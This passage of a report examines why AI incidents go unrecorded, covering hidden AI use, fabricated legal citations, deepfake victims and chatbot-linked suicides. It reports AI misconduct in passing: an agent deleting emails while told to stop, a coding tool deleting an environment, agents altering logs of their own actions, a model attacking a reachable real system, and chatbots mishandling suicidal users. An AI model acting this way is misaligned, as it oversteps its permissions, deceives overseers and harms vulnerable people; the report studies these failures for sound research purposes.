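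Forgetting is at least as likely. The 408 workers had each completed about 1,750 studies on average, about 17 of them with ChatGPT's help. Because 21 workers accounted for 64% of the 7,100 assisted submissions, a typical worker had far fewer than 17. Someone who consulted a chatbot twice in three years may not remember it, or may not think of it as help.

Errors in classifying the chats could also inflate the figure. A language model decided which chats had contributed to a study, and human reviewers agreed with it well but not perfectly. Workers took part in many studies, and one wrongly flagged submission was enough to count someone as a user. If 5% of the 7,100 flagged submissions were mistakes, spread evenly over all the workers' studies, those mistakes alone would have marked 58% of workers as users. In practice the mistakes would cluster among the heaviest ChatGPT users, so the effect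 would be smaller.

The share of submissions is a more robust figure, and it was only 1%. Simulations that Sehgal and colleagues cite suggest that AI help with 10% of responses, ten times the observed rate, might weaken a measured effect only modestly, from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. A count of hidden AI use is therefore not a measure of hidden harm.

Workers also had little reason to fear getting caught. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others, including all 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions contained multiple-choice answers, ratings or other fixed formats, which Prolific's optional AI detector does not check. An error that entered a study this way would almost certainly never appear in a list of AI incidents.

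### Shame without a rule

Other studies examine the reasons for concealment directly. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (Du and He, 2026) surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students, who rated statements on a five-point scale. The paper's model links three beliefs about AI use to fear of negative judgement, and that fear to the intention to hide AI use.

| Belief | Link to fear of judgement | Link from fear to concealment | Combined |
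|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI is risky | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Others disapprove of AI use | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| The rules are unclear | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so a student whose sense of risk was one standard deviation higher had, other things being equal, a fear of judgement 0.34 standard deviations higher. The estimates for risk and disapproval are too close to rank because their confidence intervals overlap. The measure of risk covers damage to reputation as well as academic penalties, so it partly measures shame. Students answered all the questions at once, and the outcome was an intention rather than behaviour, so the survey can't establish that these beliefs cause students to hide anything.

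For *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026), trained undergraduates interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities about how they hide AI use. One would dim the screen, and another switched tabs when a professor walked past. Several felt bad about using AI even when the course allowed it. Students also judged others for using it, and one class mocked its teacher for using AI to come up with ideas. The sample was small and included only regular AI users, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that people can feel ashamed of using AI even when they have no punishment to fear.

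Adults describe similar pressures. For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) circulated a survey through their own networks, mostly to heavy AI users, and received 52 complete responses. Some respondents were proud of their work but would hesitate to mention AI, because colleagues might think they had contributed nothing. One lecturer would keep quiet about an unsuccessful trial of AI because colleagues were too enthusiastic to hear criticism of it. In a workplace like that, people might readily admit to using AI but keep quiet when it goes wrong.

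There is some evidence that both shame and fear of punishment lead students to conceal, but no study cleanly separates the two. The evidence for shame comes from more settings, while the clearest measured gap comes from a university with severe penalties.

Either motive could also distort trends. Imas expects the shame to fade, as it did with calculators. If more users admit to relying on AI, more mistakes will be recorded as AI errors even if AI makes no more mistakes than before. Where employers encourage AI, some people may exaggerate their use of it and blame it for their own mistakes.

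### When an opponent checks

Court filings are among the few documents that someone has a strong incentive to check. Lawyers give the name and reference of each case they cite, so the other side can look it up. If a case does not exist, a judge may infer that a chatbot invented it, even if nobody admits to using one.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects these rulings in the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and Charlotin warns that the total number of fake citations must be larger. If a lawyer withdraws a faulty brief before the judge comments on it, there is no ruling to include.

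Professionals may avoid admitting an error even when questioned about it, as the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, shows. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers at first defended them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record. Fining lawyers for persisting gives them a reason to admit an error after someone challenges it, but not to report it before then.

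In a more recent Delaware case, Leiske v. Kidd, the plaintiffs' lawyers quickly admitted their mistake. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking its citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases until the defendants objected again. Both times, the court learned of the errors because the defendants had read the sources.

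Lawyers often do not know about the error until someone challenges them, so ignorance better explains their initial silence, while fear of sanctions better explains what some of them do afterwards. Neither the silence nor the later conduct is direct evidence of shame, though lawyers can lose their professional reputation as well as money.

Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate British list, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of entries fall into a category made up mainly of people representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. The entries include suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the percentages do not show which group makes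 more errors. People without lawyers may use AI more, check it less or have fewer chances to withdraw a mistake quietly.

### Is the number of fake citations falling?

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered". Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, but still considers it significant.

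Part of the fall may be due to late entries. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over about the next six months. If second-quarter cases were spread evenly, the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of these. The other 180 or so were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and more third-quarter decisions may still turn up.

Judging whether errors are rare also requires knowing how many filings involved AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their method partly on filings from Charlotin's database, where they could be confident that AI had been used. Such estimates are unreliable without calibration, as one detector flagged between 10% and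 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

AI-assisted drafting is usually harmless, so even an accurate figure would show how many filings could contain AI errors, not how many do. Those errors could include misleading summaries of real cases, which take much longer to spot than invented cases. As tools stop inventing cases, the remaining errors may be the ones that opponents and judges are least likely to catch.

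### Victims of deepfakes and fraud

People harmed by someone else's use of AI have usually broken no rule, but they may still have reasons to stay silent. Sexual deepfakes are AI-made images or videos that show a real person in a sexual scene. In sextortion, an offender threatens to release sexual material, real or fabricated, unless the victim pays or complies. Because the threat is that other people will see the images, telling a parent or the police can feel like carrying out part of it.

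Incident databases cannot show how many victims conceal AI harms out of shame or fear. The cases of synthetic sexual imagery that reach them tend to come from schools or criminal proceedings. We would expect this pattern if most victims told nobody, but also if journalists found it easier to report on cases that a school or court had confirmed.

Shame is a plausible reason for silence about sexual deepfakes, but studies of other sensitive subjects do not show how much silence it causes. The American teenagers who disclosed more to a computer than on paper were describing their own acts, not something done to them. The list experiment on wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina is more relevant because it asked about victimisation, but it was too imprecise to rule out a large amount of concealment.

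Surveys that ask victims whom they told are likely to overstate disclosure, because people who told nobody else may not tell the interviewer either. Suppose a survey includes 100 victims, of whom 20 went to the police. If 70 tell the interviewer what happened, including all 20 who went to the police, the survey will find that 29% of victims reported the crime, when the true share is 20%.

Fraud differs because victims may not know that AI was involved. Someone who hears a convincing voice on the phone cannot easily tell whether software altered it. If a victim of a scheme like the Taiwanese romance scam reports it before anyone catches the offenders, the police can record the fraud but not the voice-changing software.

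When a fraud reported to the police lacks an AI label, the better-supported explanation is that the victim did not know AI was used, because the deception works only if they do not notice it. Embarrassment may explain why other victims never go to the police. Their cases are also missing from the crime figures, so a count of reported frauds cannot show how many go unreported.

### Employees and confidentiality

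Employees who see an AI system misbehave may not be free to talk about it, even though they often have nothing to be ashamed of. The OpenAI employees who alleged pressure to keep quiet about the German wiki spoke to Reuters anonymously.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for incidents that users had chosen to make public. They looked for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend, and also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions.

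| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first automated check | 183,420 |
| Posts with reasonably clear evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, which suggests that many users do talk about AI misbehaviour, but in places where incident editors are not looking. However, nearly three-quarters of the incidents (516) had the lowest qualifying score, meaning that the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the report's credibility in some doubt.

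Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first check rose 1.7-fold. The researchers accept that users may have posted better evidence, more people may have used agents, or the models may have changed.

According to the study, the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. Professional developers may be unable to share a conversation because it contains confidential material, and less technical users may not recognise that anything unusual has happened. Both are reasonable inferences, but the study did not measure either.

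Confidentiality probably affected this search more than it would affect an ordinary survey. The researchers wanted evidence, so they collected only posts with an image or a link to a conversation. That rule would almost always exclude an employee who described an incident in general terms without showing the employer's code. Outsiders may see the damage without learning its cause. In one case in the study, an AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt an environment, causing a 13-hour outage that customers could notice but only the company could trace to the tool.

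Ignorance of incidents is better documented than confidentiality as a reason for missing reports from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been slow to notice some of their own incidents. The evidence for confidentiality is mainly the anonymous accounts from OpenAI and the researchers' inference about professional users. Shame has the least support, at least for employees who only witnessed an incident. An engineer who caused one by giving an agent too much access might feel ashamed, and would also risk losing their job.

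## How are deaths counted when a chatbot was involved?

When a person who has been confiding in a chatbot dies by suicide, the death could belong in both the country's suicide count and a global count of AI incidents. But the certifier may never see the conversations, and the company that stores them may never learn of the death.

An official count of suicides involving a chatbot would depend on four steps. The certifier has to record a suicide, someone has to find and read the conversations, someone has to judge that they mattered, and the form needs a place for that judgement. The probabilities of passing each step multiply, as they do for the six filters that AI incidents pass through. Suppose certifiers record 80 of 100 such deaths as suicides, someone reads the conversations in 16 of those cases, and the reader thinks they mattered in 8. The official count would then be eight, or zero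 if the form has no place for the finding.

Relatives may not know that the person talked to a chatbot. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Interviews with families uncovered many unrecorded suicides in Kenya and India, but interviews alone would not have revealed this woman's conversations with the chatbot.

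### What the forms can record

The ICD codes for suicide classify deaths by the kind of injury. They do not record what influenced the person, whether that was a chatbot, a website or someone else. A coroner can mention a chatbot at an inquest, but that detail is lost when a coder turns the conclusion into a code.

The United States has a more detailed register, the National Violent Death Reporting System, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It combines death certificates with reports from police and from coroners or medical examiners, and records the circumstances of each death. The South Carolina Department of Public Health's *SCVDRS SUDORS Pocket Guide* (2020) lists some of these circumstances, including relationship problems, physical illness, the loss of a home and a recent crisis. The guide was published two years before ChatGPT's release and has no heading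 for AI. It does include whether the person had recently disclosed suicidal thoughts, and to whom. Someone who had told only a chatbot would probably appear in the register as having told nobody, unless an investigator had read the conversations.

CDC's *National Violent Death Reporting System Web Coding Manual* (2022) appeared ten months before ChatGPT, and CDC has since revised it. Even if the register's staff now record chatbot use, the published figures would not yet reflect it, because the newest summary that CDC lists, from 2025, covers deaths in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. Researchers have already searched the register's written accounts of each case for signs of online activity. They could search for chatbots in the same way, but would find only those an investigator had mentioned.

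### Coroners' warnings

Coroners in England and Wales can also record a chatbot's involvement in a Prevention of Future Deaths report. If an investigation reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must send a report to a person or organisation with the power to reduce that risk. The recipient has 56 days to reply, and the Chief Coroner publishes most of the reports and responses, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

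A coroner can report a risk of future deaths even if that risk did not contribute to the death under investigation, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022). A coroner could therefore warn a chatbot company without deciding whether its product had played any part in the death.

Reports that name a chatbot are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest parallel is *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), a report about a website that was sent to Google after the death of a child in South London. The coroner concluded that the site had probably reinforced the boy's decision and so contributed to his death. Police could examine his online activity only because his parents had supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Gritt wrote that the investigation would otherwise have been "frustrated and incomplete".

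The courts' website files this report under headings including child death and suicide, but none about the internet, so anyone looking for similar reports about chatbots would have to search the text of the reports. The lack of an obvious example is only weak evidence that coroners have not encountered the problem, because inquests can take years and a coroner may have no reason to ask about a chatbot.

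### Which deaths reach a court

Most public knowledge of individual cases comes from lawsuits. By 1 December 2026, a judge in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of these cases concern deaths. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits over one teenager's death and mental health harms.

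In the Lebanese case, a 15-year-old boy died in April 2026, and his family alleges that ChatGPT contributed. Lebanese police examined his devices, but the family says it heard nothing for three months. His father eventually found American lawyers and became the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the group. A family that did not suspect the chatbot, could not open the account or could not find a lawyer abroad would not be on the list.

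The family also has to accept that a relative's most private messages may become public. Families who would rather keep a suicide out of the official record are among the least likely to accept this, so the stigma that lowers the suicide count probably lowers the number of lawsuits too. Lawsuits may also over-represent young victims and long, damaging conversations if lawyers prefer such cases.

This makes the court list a poor guide to who is at risk. Most of the well-known deaths involve teenagers, as Mengesha and colleagues observe. But *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which invited accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots, found a median age of 35. It analysed 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, friends or partners. These accounts don't represent everyone harmed either, because many described delusions and their contributors chose to come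 forward.

Lawsuits also do not match deaths one to one. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight states announced separate suits against OpenAI that shared lawyers and long identical passages. A count of court filings would include all eight. In another case, the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman are suing over a murder-suicide in which her son killed her. Suicide statistics would include his death but not hers.

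Lawsuits rarely establish whether the chatbot contributed to a death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A settlement ends a case before a court rules on the facts. Legal rules also affect how many cases are filed. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside the stricter law on defective products. If courts agree, fewer families may sue, and the number of known cases could fall even if the number of deaths did not.

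### From a handful of cases to four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method for monitoring AI incidents on the case of chatbots and self-harm. They tried to estimate how often, in 2024 and 2025, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support.

The incident databases held very few individual cases. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Only six of those 12 concerned individual people, and these included self-harm and suicidal thoughts as well as deaths. Of the rest, three covered safety tests and three described a general pattern. The OECD's monitor had one distinct case for 2024 and three for 2025.

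A larger estimate uses data from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) puts weekly users at 800 million, so about 1.2 million people have such conversations each week.

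As in surveys of suicide attempts, even a low rate of false positives can distort the total. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged just 0.05% of its other users, those errors would account for 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million. The share also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI put possible signs of a mental health emergency, such as psychosis or mania, at 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages, a figure that epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) repeats.

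Mengesha and colleagues multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users by the American share, about 18%, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then calculated:

poorly handled conversations = weekly users × 0.0015 × number of weeks × share of poor responses

The share of poor responses, taken from OpenAI's tests of its own models, was assumed to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated its default model.

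| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Poorly handled | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share poorly handled | 60% | 33% |

The number of poorly handled conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, but the total number of conversations tripled. The rate in 2025 was therefore 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.55 times the rate in 2024, a fall of 45%. (The paper prints the ratio inverted, as 3/1.7, which would give about 1.8.) The researchers class the trend as "mitigating", meaning that each conversation has become safer while more people are exposed. When they allowed for uncertainty, their model gave that label a 59% probability.

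Annual totals hide what happened within 2025. The table repeats their calculation for single months, assuming steady growth in users between the published figures.

| Month | American weekly users | Conversations that month | Share poorly handled | Poorly handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | about 160 million | about 1 million | 60% | about 620,000 |
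| December 2025 | 243 million | about 1.6 million | 8% | about 130,000 |

On these assumptions, poorly handled conversations fell by about four-fifths in the second half of 2025 and ended the period roughly where they had started, even though there were by then seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a year.

The estimates depend on assumptions that could push them in either direction:

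| Assumption | Reason for doubt | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.15% applies to every week of both years | OpenAI measured it in 2025 | Unknown |
| American users, and users of other chatbots, resemble ChatGPT's users worldwide | Services with invented characters attract more teenagers | Unknown |
| Each flagged user has one relevant conversation a week | Some have several, and some conversations last for weeks | Either way |
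| Explicit signs of planning or intent identify everyone seeking support | People with vaguer thoughts, or who self-harm without wanting to die, are left out | Too low |
| OpenAI's test results apply to ordinary conversations | OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations | Probably too high |
| Everyone used the default model | Some users could choose older models | Too low for late 2025 |

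Errors in the user numbers would hardly change the fall from 60% to 33%, because the same numbers are used to calculate both the poorly handled conversations and the total. The fall comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own products. Mengesha and colleagues found no comparable figures for Google's Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

One piece of apparent support is also circular. Their software estimated that the AI Incident Database's 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, and they describe the database counts as pointing in the same direction as their own estimate. But nearly all of that range comes from two of the general entries, and one of those reported OpenAI's statement about its users, which their own estimate also uses.

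Nobody can convert the estimate of 4 million poorly handled conversations into a number of deaths. Most people who talk to a chatbot about suicide, including most who receive a poor response, do not die by suicide, and there is no reliable figure for the share who do. The estimate is about 80 times the number of suicides in the United States in 2024, which was about 48,800 according to provisional figures in KFF Health News' *CDC*.

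### Counting referrals in California

A California law will soon produce an official count of crisis referrals made by chatbot operators. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring the user to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year.

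Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) describes a review of 143 bills, which found that 11 states had enacted 20 laws directly regulating AI in mental health by May 2025. Several of the laws concern the response to self-harm, including one that New York enacted in 2025.

California's figure will count the times a chatbot detects a crisis and responds with a referral. Crises it misses will not be counted, so a company with poor detection could report a reassuringly low number. Better detection would raise the figure even if no more users were in distress. The law does not require operators to report how many users they have, which is needed to calculate a rate.

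The referral reports cannot contain personal information about users. This protects people who would otherwise be afraid to confide in a chatbot, but it also prevents officials from using the reports to find out whether someone who received a referral later died. California also requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, but a single death linked to a chatbot would not fit any of them.

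### What doctors wrote down

Medical records may contain cases that no lawyer or journalist has heard of. In one of Denmark's five regions, researchers searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 other spellings. These terms appeared in 181 of 10.7 million notes, covering 126 patients. Two assessors judged that 38 patients might have been harmed by using a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them and suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. According to the notes, 32 patients also used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for companionship.

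The Danish doctors had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so 38 is probably an undercount of possible cases. The researchers warned that the count does not measure how common such harm is and is not evidence that chatbots caused it.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among patients with psychosis, 73 had relevant mentions of AI in their records between December 2022 and April 2026. Three raters divided them into groups:

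| What the records described | Patients |
|---|---|
| A chatbot seemed to trigger or worsen the psychosis, or to become part of it | 28 |
| Neutral use of a chatbot | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no evidence that the patient had used a chatbot | 28 |

Counting every record that mentioned AI would have given a total of 73, more than two and a half times the number of patients the raters thought a chatbot had affected. A mention of AI in the notes does not mean that the patient used it, because people have delusions about the technology of their time.

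The researchers point out that most of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that tended to agree with its users. But so did about 22 of the 40 months they searched, so more than half of the cases would probably have fallen in that period even at a constant monthly rate. Chatbot use was also growing, and doctors who had read about "AI psychosis" may have become more likely to record it.

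Lindo (2026), in *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, audited the records of 28 patients, three of whom attributed worsening suicidal thoughts to chatbots. None of the three studies was designed to count deaths. They depend on what patients mentioned and doctors recorded. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that a psychiatrist may not know what a chatbot has told a patient.

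The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often and for what. If clinicians do, the records will contain many more cases, even if chatbots are doing no more harm than before.

### Used a chatbot, or harmed by one?

Counts can also include deaths that a chatbot did not affect. If a third of the people who died by suicide in the United States in 2024 had used a chatbot in their last weeks (an illustrative share), that would be about 16,000 deaths, even if chatbots had influenced none of them. A conversation about suicide is stronger evidence of influence than chatbot use alone, but people often seek someone to talk to because they are already in crisis. Some people who died would have had such conversations even if the chatbot had responded well.

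News coverage can blur this distinction, and automated databases can then remove it. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, covers the Danish study. The monitor's software labelled the case an "incident" on the grounds that chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers had not claimed a causal effect and did not mention suicides in their published results.

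The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) treats OpenAI's figures as evidence of a "direct or indirect causal link" between ChatGPT and harm. Those figures show how many users appear to be in distress, not whether the chatbot made their distress worse. Another OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* (2026), combines several reports about young Americans into a single incident. It attributes suicides partly to chatbots but gives no number of deaths, so it could lead readers to overestimate the evidence while undercounting the people involved.

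A similar error could enter an official register if it had one box for "AI involved". One investigator might tick it for anyone with a ChatGPT account, and another only after reading a harmful exchange. Separate entries for whether the person used a chatbot, discussed suicide with it and received a harmful response would keep those facts apart. Investigators would still have to consider everything else in the person's life to judge whether the response contributed to the death. In the case report on mania, doctors made that kind of judgement about a living patient and concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

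## Where does the comparison with suicide statistics fail?

Counts of AI incidents have no equivalent of the death register that suicide statistics start from. A certifier can register a suicide correctly without knowing that the person had talked to a chatbot. If the same chatbot gives another user an equally poor answer and that user comes to no harm, nobody has to register anything. The table compares suicide statistics and AI incident counts on this and other points.

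| | Suicide | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows of it | Relatives, police and doctors, usually within days | Sometimes only the user, only the developer, or nobody |
| Who may hide it, and why | Relatives, from grief, shame or fear of the law or an insurer; officials, to spare them | Developers and deployers, from fear of liability and competitors; users, from shame or fear of punishment; offenders, to avoid arrest |
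| Who classifies it | A certifier, usually independent of the family | Often the developer; otherwise volunteer editors or software that scans the news |
| What record exists | A compulsory death certificate | No general public record, but sometimes detailed private logs |
| Denominator | The population | The number of uses, which outsiders seldom know |

Some of these differences make AI incidents harder to count than suicides, and others could make them easier.

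### A certificate or a log

Detection, the first of the six filters, removes few suicides in countries with good death registration, because a death leaves a body and the law requires a certificate. A suicide misclassified as another kind of death is still in the register, so researchers can reconsider it decades later.

Many AI incidents leave nothing comparable to a registered death. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that harms that build up slowly, without a single triggering event, are unlikely to reach an incident database, and gives a gradual loss of human creativity as an example. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about children who slowly become dependent on an AI system. Suicide attempts are a closer match than suicides, since nobody has to register them either.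 But people who have attempted suicide generally know it, while people whom an AI system has gradually influenced may not.

AI counts have one advantage over suicide statistics, because most people harmed by AI are alive and can be asked what happened, whereas nobody can ask a person who has died what they intended. The databases have made little use of this. Every incident in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came through a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none includes a child's own account.

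When an AI system leaves records, they can be far more detailed than the evidence a coroner sees. A coroner reconstructs a person's last days from relatives' memories, medical notes and police reports. A developer's logs may contain every instruction an agent received, every action it took and the reasoning it wrote down at the time. Ezell and colleagues note that developers also have full access to the system and know which tools they gave it. The evidence about an AI incident therefore often exists, but outside investigators have trouble getting permission to read it.

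Access to logs may not reveal every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the failures, so even a complete log may contain problems that no software has flagged. Logs are also less trustworthy if the system under investigation can change them, and AI agents have sometimes altered records of their own actions.

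Privacy is a harder problem for chatbot logs than for inquests. A coroner's file mainly concerns one person, but a search of the logs could expose the conversations of millions of people who had no part in any incident. Removing names only partly solves this, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data.

### Intent and contribution

Someone certifying a possible suicide usually knows which injury or illness killed the person, and has to decide whether the person meant to die. For the editor of an AI incident database, the hard part is deciding how far the AI system contributed to the harm, and the editor seldom needs to know what anyone intended.

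*From Incidents to Insights* describes a case that shows how hard it can be to attribute harm to an AI system. An algorithm that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model. If a patient had been harmed, an investigator would have had to consider the model, the hospital's settings and the doctors' decisions, and ask what the doctors would have done without the algorithm.

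Certifiers must decide whether a person intended to die, a yes-or-no question even though intent is often uncertain and some people are ambivalent about dying. An AI system's contribution to a harm is a matter of degree. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters using the OECD's proposed form would state whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and could choose from categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. Under the European Commission's template, reporters give a likely cause at first and leave the definite one to a final report. Two editors could agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether the system contributed enough to make it an AI incident. More evidence would not resolve that disagreement, though it can resolve a coroner's doubt about intent.

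An AI agent's misbehaviour also raises a question much like intent, because a developer that calls the event misalignment is making a claim about why the agent acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated how sure they were that an AI agent had acted in each of their 16 entries, and how sure they were of the explanation. For 13 entries they had high confidence that an agent had acted, but they had high confidence in the explanation for only one, an academic experiment on pricing.

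Unlike coroners, AI researchers can rerun the same situation with one thing changed. In one of Anthropic's hacking incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had treated a real company's system as a legitimate target because the system was reachable. When the researchers reran the situation with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often.

### Shame and liability

Families and firms both withhold some events at the disclosure stage, but for different reasons. Families who conceal a suicide act mostly from grief and shame. Firms stay silent mainly because of liability and competition, though their employees may feel shame. Unlike a family, a firm is compared with its rivals, so if it searches its logs more carefully than they do and reports what it finds, it will look more dangerous.

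American securities filings give some evidence of how firms decide what to disclose. Listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable for misstatements. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings from before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company's filings never mentioned that type of risk. Filings had covered the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or democratic processes. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

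We would expect this pattern if firms disclose the risks that could cost them money. It is not evidence of concealment, because the rules do not require companies to list harms to other people. But it suggests that firms would disclose more if withholding information cost them more. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

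Nobody would sensibly apply such pressure to bereaved families, who are more likely to speak openly if stigma declines, if the law stops treating suicide as a crime and if researchers keep their answers confidential.

Confidentiality might help with the reporting of both suicides and AI incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an American system in which NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems on behalf of the aviation regulator. Other aviation schemes offer limited immunity from enforcement to people who report voluntarily. Immunity helps someone who fears punishment, but not a family that fears gossip. It would only partly reassure a firm, since victims could still sue.

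Users who hide a chatbot's mistakes are more like families who conceal a suicide than firms are. A student may feel ashamed of relying on AI and also fear expulsion, so research on suicide is probably more useful for understanding under-reporting by users than by developers.

### What the law punishes

Laws against attempted suicide punish the act, so anyone who reports an attempt is reporting an offence, and fewer cases enter the official record. AI reporting laws mostly punish failure to report, which should bring more cases into the record.

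In practice the contrast is weaker. A report may reveal a breach of another law or help someone who is suing, so a firm still has a reason to argue that an event falls below the reporting threshold. A firm can also have fewer incidents to report by not looking for them, much as a family could keep the police away by not calling an ambulance. Some AI rules do punish the act itself. The Vietnamese university that could expel students for repeated cheating gave them the same kind of reason to stay silent as a law against attempted suicide.

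### Who decides what to call it

A coroner normally has no connection with the person who died and no stake in the conclusion, although local opinion may influence an elected coroner. An AI developer, by contrast, often classifies its own events and, as Lemieux and Abouzeid note, also controls the record and the timing of any disclosure.

Developers and deployers seldom explain their incidents in public. By March 2025 the editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 reports as official responses, but *From Incidents to Insights* found that only five were proactive statements by the organisation responsible. In all five, the organisation said it intended to learn from the event, but none explained what it had learned. In other cases the organisation had only answered a private question, such as one from a journalist, and often blamed a third party or the user.

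Some AI incidents have no identifiable organisation to classify them. For 9.4% of the incidents in that analysis, nobody knew who had developed or used the system, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

### How large is one incident?

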